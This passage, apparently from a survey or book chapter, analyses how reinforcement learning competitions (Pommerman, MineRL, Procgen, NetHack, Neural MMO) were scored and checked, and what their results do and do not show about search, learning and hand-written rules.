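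In Pommerman, an agent receives no reward until the game ends. Early in training it tends to blow itself up, so it learns to avoid laying bombs, although it needs them to attack. Resnick and colleagues found that neither DQN nor PPO learned to beat SimpleAgent, a rule-based player supplied with the game, without very large batches of experience and a shaped reward.

Competitors submitted their agents as containers. On each turn, the organisers' program sent the observation to an address in the container, called the `act` endpoint, and received a number from 0 to 5 for the chosen action. Competitors could use any programming language and any method. If an agent took longer than 100 milliseconds to answer, it stayed still for that turn. This limit was a rule of the competition rather than of the game, so an agent that did badly in the contest because it was slow could still do well in published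 research.

Resnick and colleagues held a free-for-all contest with eight entrants in June 2018. The winner used tree search, which examines the consequences of possible moves before choosing one. It won 22 of its 35 matches, and the runner-up, an improved version of the baseline agent, won eight. There are 35 ways to choose three opponents from the other seven, so each agent probably faced every trio once. No agent would then have gained from facing weaker opponents, but a single game against each trio still leaves a lot to chance.

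### The NeurIPS 2018 tournament

The team contest at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018 had 25 participants. It used double elimination, in which a team is eliminated after losing two rounds. A team won a round by winning two games. The organisers replayed a tied game once, and if the replay was also tied, they switched to a board whose outer squares gradually turn into walls.

Tree-search teams took the first three places. *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) describes the method used by the winner, HakozakiJunctions, and by dypm, which came third. Eisenach, another search agent, came second. The best learned agent, Navocado, came fourth. Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) trained it with A2C, as described in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes the second-best learned agent,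 which used PPO. It came fifth overall, according to RBC Borealis, the research institute behind it.

The tournament produced a clear winner from very few games. HakozakiJunctions beat Eisenach four times, lost to it twice and tied once, but never played dypm. Eisenach never played either of the learned agents, Navocado and Skynet. Navocado finished above Skynet after winning two of their eight games, losing one and tying five.

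Osogami and Takahashi therefore reran the submitted containers, with 1,000 games between each pair of teams. Each cell shows wins, losses and ties for the team in that row:

| | Hakozaki | Eisenach | dypm | Navocado | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakozaki | | 490 / 139 / 371 | 279 / 221 / 500 | 694 / 3 / 303 | 845 / 7 / 148 |
| Eisenach | 139 / 490 / 371 | | 403 / 492 / 105 | 866 / 85 / 49 | 918 / 55 / 27 |
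| dypm | 221 / 279 / 500 | 492 / 403 / 105 | | 935 / 12 / 53 | 969 / 0 / 31 |
| Navocado | 3 / 694 / 303 | 85 / 866 / 49 | 12 / 935 / 53 | | 198 / 50 / 752 |
| Skynet | 7 / 845 / 148 | 55 / 918 / 27 | 0 / 969 / 31 | 50 / 198 / 752 | |

The search agents won 87% of their games against the learned agents and lost fewer than 3%, so chance in the tournament bracket doesn't explain why they came out ahead. Osogami and Takahashi warn that their computer may have suited the learned agents less well than the contest's hardware did, but that difference would have to account for a very large gap.

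The order within the top three is less certain. Eisenach beat dypm four times and lost once in the tournament, but dypm won more of their games in the rerun. The difference may be partly because dypm cannot check how long it is taking and sometimes missed the 100-millisecond limit during the contest. It may also be luck, since at the rerun's win rates, ignoring ties, Eisenach would still win about 43% of rounds against dypm.

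The order also depends on which opponents count and how. The rerun gives these totals:

| Team | Wins against the other two search teams | Wins against all four rivals | Wins minus losses against all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakozaki | 769 | 2,308 | 1,938 |
| dypm | 713 | 2,617 | 1,923 |
| Eisenach | 542 | 2,326 | 1,204 |

Hakozaki, the tournament winner, leads against strong opponents but has the fewest wins of the three when games against the learned agents are included. It almost never lost to Navocado but tied with it 303 times, while dypm tied with it only 53 times. A league that awarded points only for wins would have put dypm first. If each loss cancelled a win, Hakozaki would be ahead by 15 games out of 4,000, which is practically even.

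### Why search beat learning

Pommerman's rules are public and simple enough to simulate, so an agent that can see a bomb can calculate where the flames will go. If only one route leads to safety, search can find it. A learned policy has to recognise the situation from training and choose the right move several times in a row.

Ordinary search, however, is too slow. Four agents with six actions each have 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations of actions per turn. A bomb takes ten turns to explode, and searching ten turns ahead in full would mean checking about 10³¹ sequences in 100 milliseconds. Eisenach's fast C++ code searched only about two turns ahead on average.

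Osogami and Takahashi solved this by branching only on the first turn, after which their agents follow one fixed scenario for at least ten more turns. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic, because each opponent spreads to every square it could reach, as though it could be in several places at once. It takes little time to compute and helps the agent rank its possible moves. It does not guarantee safety, because it ignores that other agents can kick bombs, and dypm lets the other agents move for only a limited number of turns.

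The agent then measures how easily each player could survive. In dypm, this is the number of combinations of square and turn from which the player can still reach the end of the scenario alive. The agent prefers actions that give a high value of

(own survivability × partner's survivability) / (product of the opponents' survivabilities)

Suppose an agent and a nearby opponent each have a survivability of 20. Laying a bomb would reduce the agent's to 15 and the opponent's to 5. If the other players are unaffected, the ratio rises from 20/20 = 1 to 15/5 = 3, so the agent lays the bomb.

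Osogami and Takahashi tested the effect of pessimism by playing dypm against a copy of itself with the pessimistic spreading turned off. When both sides were identical, dypm won 36.9% of 1,000 games. When they let opponents spread for three turns, the setting used in the contest, it won 77.8%.

Gao and colleagues trained Skynet, a learned agent, partly against opponents that moved at random but avoided danger and never laid bombs. Skynet never won as many as 20% of its games against them, and nearly all the others were draws. It had learned to stay alive but could rarely corner even a harmless opponent, which also helps to explain its 752 ties with Navocado. More training might have helped, since the team had to submit the network at the deadline, after 955 rounds of 120 games. Skynet needed only a few milliseconds per move and left most of the time allowed unused.

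Peng and colleagues trained Navocado on 220 processor cores and 32 graphics processors, and report that it improved over dozens of days. They had a population of agents play one another, removed the lowest-ranked, and gradually raised the discount factor so that the remaining agents learned to plan further ahead. They call the agent highly reproducible, but they also describe team members trying different reward functions during the contest and using the ranking to see whose worked best, a process another laboratory could not easily repeat.

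Both learned agents, Navocado and Skynet, also used hand-built parts. Navocado's network chose a destination square, and a standard route-finding algorithm worked out how to get there. Skynet had a filter that blocked moves into flames and other obviously fatal actions. The search agents set some of their parameters by playing against themselves. The contest therefore compared mixtures of hand-built and learned parts, and the agents with more hand-built planning won.

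That is good evidence about this game under these rules, but much weaker evidence about search and learning in general, because search had an accurate simulator of the game and many real tasks lack one. Search would probably have done even better with a longer time limit, and learning might have done better with a longer preparation period.

### Scores that depend on the opponent

In Learning to Run, 40 metres means the same thing whoever else enters. A win rate in Pommerman depends on the opponents. If agent i beats opponent j with probability Pᵢⱼ, and opponent j makes up a share wⱼ of its games, then

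win rate of i = Σⱼ wⱼ Pᵢⱼ

A new entrant changes the shares, so it can change an agent's score even if the agent plays exactly as before.

Skynet shows how large this effect can be. Gao and colleagues report that it won about 70% of games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only about 10% against CautiousTeam, whose agents are SimpleAgents changed mainly to lay a bomb only when it is certain to kill an opponent. At those rates, Skynet would win about 64% of its games if SimpleAgents made up 90% of its opponents and CautiousTeam the rest, but about 16% if the shares were reversed.

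SimpleAgent is a particularly poor benchmark because learning agents can exploit a flaw in it. RBC Borealis describes an agent that waited for SimpleAgent to lay a bomb, then tried to enter the same square as SimpleAgent at the same time, which makes the game send both players back. By repeating the move, the agent kept SimpleAgent next to its own bomb until the bomb exploded. The agent won without laying any bombs, but this strategy made it an easy target for other opponents. Gao and colleagues therefore trained Skynet against opponents that never lay bombs and so cannot kill themselves by mistake.

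SimpleAgent is too weak to distinguish strong agents well, because nearly all of them beat it. The pessimistic scenarios raised dypm's win rate against SimpleAgent from 92.6% to 99.7%, a gain of seven points. Against dypm without pessimism, the same change raised the win rate by 41 points. Testing only against SimpleAgent would have greatly understated the improvement.

CautiousTeam came seventh in December. RBC Borealis had entered it to check a suspicion that it might be as strong as the June winner, and says the result seems to support this. The support is weak, because the June contest had different opponents and was a free-for-all in which agents could see the whole board.

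Organisers can make results from different years more comparable by keeping some old opponents. AIcrowd's *Visual Doom AI Competition 2018*, the results page of a contest based on a shooting game, describes a final between six agents: three new ones, the two best from 2017 and the best from 2016. They played on ten maps that the entrants had not seen. If a new agent beats last year's winner in the same matches, it has directly shown progress, at least against that opponent. The old agents' strengths and weaknesses still affect the final ranking, because the new agents play against them.

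### What each contest fixed

Both contests controlled the test closely and left preparation almost entirely to the entrants:

| | Learning to Run | Pommerman, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Same courses for every finalist | Random boards, and opponents set by the draw |
| Score | Distance, with a negligible penalty | Rounds won |
| Final sample | Ten runs per submission | A few games per pair, and none for some |
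| Limit on each action | Fixed amount of simulated time | 100 milliseconds of real time |
| Training data and computation | Free | Free |
| Hand-built rules | Free | Free |
| Algorithm | Free | Free |

Learning to Run was the better measurement because every finalist ran the same courses. An unusually hard course affected them all, whereas a Pommerman team could meet a strong opponent early while its rival met a weak one. However, Pommerman's time limit restricted how much computation an agent could use while playing, which matters when one entry plans ahead and another only runs a small network.

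Pommerman's containers also let researchers check the result afterwards. Osogami and Takahashi had the actual agents, so they could replace a handful of games with thousands. They could not test the training methods this way, because rerunning Navocado's container only produces more games by the same agent. To test the methods, organisers would have to retrain the entries themselves, as some later competitions did.

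Unlimited preparation suits a contest meant to find the best agent. A hospital that wanted to simulate a patient's walk would not care whether the controller came from DDPG or a handwritten rule. But unlimited preparation becomes a problem when a later paper cites a high place in the contest as evidence for the algorithm.

### Later contests and papers

The Learning to Run organisers set a different task the following year. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) collects solutions to that contest, in which a body with an artificial leg had to match a target velocity that changed over time. Learning to Run had scored distance in metres, which can't be compared with a score for matching a velocity, so the two leaderboards don't show how much the field improved in a year.

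In *Exciting Action*, Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) trace much of the research on muscle-driven movement to NeurIPS contests in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2023. The 2023 contest was part of MyoChallenge, a newer series built on the MuJoCo simulator. By 2025 the series had moved on to table tennis and football. Researchers have converted well-known body models to MuJoCo from OpenSim, the simulator used in Learning to Run, but the conversion loses some biological accuracy. "Musculoskeletal running" results from the two simulators are therefore not directly comparable.

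The 2017 results may also apply less well to the larger models. According to Geiß and colleagues, entrants in the early contests often used DDPG with random noise that changes gradually over time, which worked because the bodies had relatively few muscles. They argue that such methods don't explore well enough with more muscles. Their model has 92 muscle-tendon units, about five times as many as Learning to Run's, and learns by imitating recordings of human movement. The 2017 organisers had designed their obstacle courses so that an agent could not succeed just by following recorded motion.

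Pommerman returned to NeurIPS in 2019 with a version in which partners could exchange messages (Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues, 2019, *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*). An agent from 2018 would not have used the messages, so results from the two years again come from different tasks.

Researchers who used Pommerman outside the contests usually tested their agents against the built-in players. Meisheri and colleagues first trained a network to imitate SimpleAgent, then improved it with PPO over 100,000 games. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports win rates of 40% to 43% against three SimpleAgents in the free-for-all, and 65% to 76% against a SimpleAgent team. Four equal players would each win at most 25% of free-for-all games, so the lower range is still a substantial achievement. Resnick and colleagues report that a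 SimpleAgent playing against three others wins about 20% of games, since many end in a draw.

Those percentages come from three trials of 100 games each. Some other results come from far fewer games. *Automated Gaming Pommerman*, a student project by Singh, Dhull and colleagues (2019), tested a DQN agent in about five games against three SimpleAgents, and the agent lost them all. An agent as good as SimpleAgent, with a 25% chance of winning each game, would win none of five games about 24% of the time. The project's best agent imitated SimpleAgent and won about 25% of its games, which is roughly what a perfect copy should achieve.

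*Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) still used the game, combining a series of increasingly difficult opponents with self-play among a population of agents. Anyone comparing such work with the 2018 entries should run the original containers and check the game's settings in the code, because published descriptions differ on how much of the board an agent can see. For the team game, Resnick and colleagues give a view of 5 by 5 squares, Peng and colleagues 7 by 7, Gao and colleagues four squares in each direction (9 by 9), and Meisheri and colleagues five in each direction (11 by 11). The discrepancy did not affect the tournament's ranking, because all the entrants played in the organisers' software, but someone who rebuilt the game from one of these descriptions could easily create a different task.

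## Competitions that score the training procedure

In the Learning to Run and Pommerman competitions, teams trained their agents privately, so a good result could come from the algorithm, weeks of computing time or handwritten rules. Some organisers have tried to rule out the effects of extra computing time and handwritten rules by asking for the training code, running it themselves from random initial weights, and scoring the agent it produces. They usually also change the task, so that knowledge of the published version is less useful.

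### Unseen variants in the early competitions

Researchers held reinforcement learning competitions every year from 2006 (*The Reinforcement Learning Competitions*, 2010). The organisers of the 2008 contest, which had six problems, redesigned the evaluation to encourage robust learning methods (Whiteson, Tanner and White, *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, 2010). Many of the competitions' problems were families of related tasks, and entrants could practise on a few members of a family before being tested on others. In Tetris, for example, the organisers used 15 variants for the "proving" runs and a different 15 for the tests (Tanner, *First Dump of the Secret Code*, post to the contest's forum, 2008).

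An agent did not know which variant it faced, so it had to learn during the test, and its score reflected how well it learned. This comes closer to comparing algorithms than testing a frozen policy does. However, an entrant could still prepare most of its solution beforehand, for instance by building ten helicopter controllers and using the test only to find out which one suited the wind. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues later made the general case for unseen test environments. The 2014 contest still aimed to encourage "very general learning agents" (Dimitrakakis, Li and Tziortziotis, *The Reinforcement Learning Competition 2014*, 2014).

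### How MineRL blocked hand-coded knowledge

MineRL, a contest first held in 2019, also controlled the preparation. The agent plays Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting tools, and has 15 minutes of game time to find a diamond. It starts at a random place with no possessions, and sees a small image of its surroundings and a list of what it is carrying. It earns a reward the first time it obtains each item on the way to a diamond:

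| Reward | Earned for the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Log |
| 2 | Planks |
| 4 | Crafting table, and again for the first stick |
| 8 | Wooden pickaxe |
| 16 | Stone |
| 32 | Stone pickaxe, and again for the first furnace |
| 64 | Iron ore |
| 128 | Iron ingot |
| 256 | Iron pickaxe |
| 1,024 | Diamond |

*Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 rules. In Round 1, teams submitted agents they had trained themselves. In Round 2, they submitted only code, which the organisers ran for up to four days on one graphics processor. The code could use 8 million frames of play, about 111 hours, and a dataset of 60 million frames recorded from human players.

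The simplest way for an entrant to build knowledge of Minecraft into an agent is to train a policy beforehand and hide it in the submission. Retraining from random weights is meant to prevent this, and in 2019 the organisers also deleted any file larger than 4 megabytes. A file of that size can still hold about a million network weights, so the limit alone would not stop someone from hiding a small policy.

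The entrant might instead write a script, such as "if you have a log, make planks". The 2020 organisers made this difficult by disguising the inventory and the actions. They trained one network, the encoder g, to turn each real action x into a vector of 64 numbers between −1 and 1, and another, the decoder f, to turn vectors back into actions. An agent outputs a vector z, and the game carries out f(z). In simplified form, training minimised

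average over x of [mismatch(f(g(x)), x) + excess(g(x))] + average over z of excess(f(z))

where "excess" measures how far a result lies outside its permitted range. The mismatch term keeps every real action available. The two excess terms keep the encoded vectors within range and make random vectors decode to valid actions. The organisers disguised the inventory in the same way. No number in the vector stands for "log" or "make planks", so the entrant has nothing to refer to in the script.

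The image remained undisguised, so the entrant could try to detect trees by their colour. But in Round 2 the organisers changed the game's textures, the effects of actions and some of the game's dynamics. A detector that looks for the usual brown trunks could fail after these changes, while a learning algorithm can adapt to the new textures when it is retrained.

The entrant might also add a reward for approaching trees. The rules banned this, along with hand-made image filters and switching between policies on hand-written conditions. They allowed a general curiosity bonus and a learned controller that chooses between policies. Enforcing such rules requires people to read the code. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) report in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a committee spent more hours on this than expected in 2019.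 They also report that all nine of that year's top teams had simplified the set of actions, often by removing ones that human experts rarely used. The organisers introduced the disguise in response.

### What the 2020 teams achieved

The 2020 contest had 95 teams, up from 47, but only 513 submissions, down from 662. Guss and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the pandemic. In Round 1, 36 teams scored above zero and 17 beat the best baseline, which scored 2.94. Seven teams scored above zero in Round 2, and none found a diamond. The leading scores were:

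| Team | Round 1, trained by the team | Round 2, trained by the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| cit-ec.de (later disqualified) | 6.40 | 72.51 |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 |

The organisers disqualified the original winner after publishing these results. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) say in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the team broke the rules, but they don't say which rule. That left HelloWorld with the best valid score. It divided each episode into stages according to the reward earned so far, trained a policy for each stage, and trained another policy to choose between them. It tested several algorithms for each stage, including some that imitate the human recordings.

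The team michal_opanowicz relied on imitation alone and used none of the 8 million frames. Like several other teams, it grouped the disguised human actions into clusters (120 for this team) and trained a network to predict which cluster a person would choose next. This method does not require knowing what any action does. The team NoActionWasted found that learning the disguised actions directly failed, and that using too few clusters lost rare but important actions.

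Each final score is an average over 200 episodes played by one trained agent, so very different agents can score about 39. An agent that always obtains everything up to stone and then stops scores 35. One that obtains everything up to an iron pickaxe in 7% of episodes, and nothing in the rest, scores about 38.

Guss and colleagues consider the design a success. They report that the disguise "completely prevented" teams from reshaping the actions or engineering features by hand, and call the successful entries "certifiably reproducible". Retraining showed that the code could produce a good agent on the organisers' machines, but not that it obeyed every rule. The later disqualification shows that the checks during the contest missed at least one violation.

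They also acknowledge that knowledge of Minecraft still influenced the entries. Everyone knew that the game requires a long series of steps, so methods that divide a task into stages were an obvious choice. They suggest also training each submission on a second, unrelated game.

Under the new rules, the mean of the top nine final scores fell from 25.84 in 2019 to 16.42 in 2020, counting two empty places as zero. Without the disqualified entry, the 2020 mean would be about 8.4. The disguise may explain some of the drop, but the teams and the computing limits had also changed.

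### Whether repeated contests reward new algorithms

Guss and colleagues argue that when organisers repeat a contest on the same task, success comes to depend more on knowledge of that task and less on new algorithms. This is less of a problem for self-driving cars, where solving the task is valuable in itself. A better way to find diamonds in Minecraft is useful to other researchers mainly if the method works on other tasks.

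The 2021 contest gives some support to this argument. WinOrGoHome came second in the restricted track by improving NoActionWasted's imitation method from the year before, raising its score from 12.79 to 22.97. One of its changes gave more weight to moments when the disguised part of the observation changed sharply. The team made this change because it knew that this part described the inventory and the item in hand, even though the disguise hid the meaning of each number.

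The winner, X3, is better evidence that a repeated contest can still produce new methods. It scored 76.97, almost twice HelloWorld's result, by combining learned sub-policies with several techniques for learning from images and demonstrations.

The 2021 organisers also added an open track for newcomers, with almost no restrictions. Teams could write rules by hand, train for as long as they liked and submit the finished agent. Three teams appear among the leaders in both final rankings:

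| Team | Restricted track | Open track |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 76.97 | 442.38 |
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | 645.55 |
| zhongguodui | 8.84 | 349.97 |

X3 and WinOrGoHome swapped places in the rankings between the restricted and open tracks. For the open track, WinOrGoHome designed 20 useful actions by hand and trained on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the restricted track's limit. Its agent found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. X3 used a learning algorithm only for chopping down trees and wrote rules for everything else, and its agent found diamonds in about 10% of episodes. Several rules differed between the tracks, so the scores don't show how much each restriction mattered.

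### Hidden games in Procgen

The 2020 Procgen contest, based on simple games with randomly generated levels, tested algorithms on some games that the entrants had never seen. Minecraft, by contrast, is recognisable to its players even when its textures change. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers used 16 public games and created four hidden ones. For each game, they trained a new agent from the submitted code for up to 8 million steps, within two hours on one graphics processor. Nobody could write a strategy for a hidden game, so all the leading entries were learning algorithms.

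The final had two tracks. One limited training to 200 levels of each game and tested the agent on 1,000 random ones, and the other placed no limit on the number of training levels. Some of the normalised scores were:

| Team | Base algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
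| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won both tracks with PPG, an extension of PPO. With only 200 levels, however, MSRL closed about 80% of the gap between the baseline and TRI using PPO, mainly by tuning the settings, adjusting the network size and adding a standard penalty on large weights. The organisers retrained the entries under a strict budget but did not limit earlier tuning, so the results show that TRI submitted the best training procedure but don't establish that PPG is better than PPO. Schapke's entry came second with unlimited levels but eighth with 200, so the ranking also depended on whether the test measured learning speed or generalisation.

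The scoring rule favoured inconsistent entries. The organisers trained each finalist's code three times per track and kept the highest overall score. If scores are normally distributed across trials, the best of three averages about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. An algorithm with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.01 would get about 0.51, while one with a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would get about 0.52 and win. Averaging the three trials would have used the same computing time and removed this advantage.

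### Hand-written agents in NetHack

The 2021 NetHack Challenge let hand-written and learned agents compete directly. NetHack is a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, in which a character who dies must start again in a new dungeon. Entrants submitted finished agents, which the organisers did not retrain. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that hand-written programs took the top three places. The best had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track.

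That entry, RAPH, was itself a hybrid, with a neural network controlling fighting and hand-written rules handling tasks such as eating and exploring. The winning program, AutoAscend, had rules for when to interrupt one activity for another, such as stopping exploration when a monster appeared. A programmer can write "eat when hungry" in a few lines, but a learning agent has to discover from rare rewards that eating matters hundreds of moves later.

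Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the gap at more than fourfold, perhaps because they compared AutoAscend with a fully neural agent. They extended AutoAscend's code to generate a large set of demonstrations and trained better neural agents on them. Their best agent had a median score 25% higher than earlier neural agents that could also practise in the game, but it remained well behind AutoAscend.

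MineRL's restricted track would have excluded AutoAscend. Excluding such agents makes sense for comparing learning algorithms, but a contest that does so can't show whether learning is the best way to play. The NetHack contest's rules were also flawed because they ranked agents mainly by the game's points. Some agents protected their scores by ending episodes early or staying on the first level, which made no progress towards winning.

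### Retraining only the finalists

In a 2023 contest based on Neural MMO, a game in which 128 agents gather food, fight and trade, the organisers checked the top five teams' entries by reading their code and retraining each model for eight hours. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams could train for the equivalent of eight hours on one A100 graphics processor. The teams submitted finished policies, which the organisers tested on new maps and on tasks that mostly differed from those in training.

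Four of the five submissions kept their rank. The fifth, from the team Mori, did not quite reproduce its result, which the organisers attributed to variation between seeds rather than cheating. In its own account, Mori recommends treating the seed as a setting to tune and searching for a lucky one, but admits that this doesn't improve the method. Testing only the submitted policy would not reveal such a search, but retraining with a new seed can.

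The retraining check was fairly lenient. The two joint winners completed about 25% of the tasks and the third team about 13%, so a retrained model's score could change considerably without the team moving between second and third place. Because the organisers had faster hardware, the retrained models also took 15 to 22 million steps, compared with 10 million for the original baseline.

Unlike MineRL and Procgen, the contest also banned large hyperparameter searches. The organisers said they would investigate any settings tuned to several significant digits. The ban was hard to enforce because teams could avoid suspicion by rounding their numbers.

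### The price of retraining

In the 2019 MineRL final, 13 teams could each submit up to five training programs, and each program ran for six days. If every team had used its full allowance, the organisers would have needed 390 machine-days. They could not use faster computers to shorten the runs, because the time limit assumed particular hardware. The results were late. Procgen's final needed less computing: ten teams, 20 games, three trials and two tracks required at most 2,400 hours, or 100 days, on one graphics processor. Neural MMO's organisers lost 90% of the computing and technical support promised to them, and had to drop one track and rewrite the evaluation while the contest was under way.

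These computing demands explain why organisers retrain each entry so few times. MineRL trained each submission once and ranked teams by their best submission, so a team that submitted five versions had five chances of a lucky run. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each algorithm, by the power formula given earlier. Training one submission from each of the 13 finalists of 2019 that many times would have taken 1,248 machine-days.

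Strict rules can also discourage entrants. Kanervisto and colleagues concluded that MineRL's restrictions had limited active participation to highly skilled specialists. After they added an easier open track, submissions rose to 1,190, but the number of teams fell to 59, and 36 entries in the restricted track scored above zero, the same number as in 2020. Retraining itself need not deter entrants, since Procgen received 4,805 submissions. Its short training runs probably helped, because entrants could test an idea in hours rather than days.

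The limits also affect which methods look good. In MineRL, 8 million frames cover about 444 full-length episodes, and an agent earns the reward for a wooden pickaxe at most once per episode, so an algorithm that needs a thousand examples of that reward can't succeed by practice alone, even if it might do well with more data. In Procgen, the two-hour limit penalised slow computation as well as inefficient use of data. Mohanty and colleagues report that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, slowed training too much. They suspect that methods with extra learning tasks did worse because they completed fewer training steps in the time allowed. A researcher with a week to train the same agents could reasonably choose a method that did badly in the contest.
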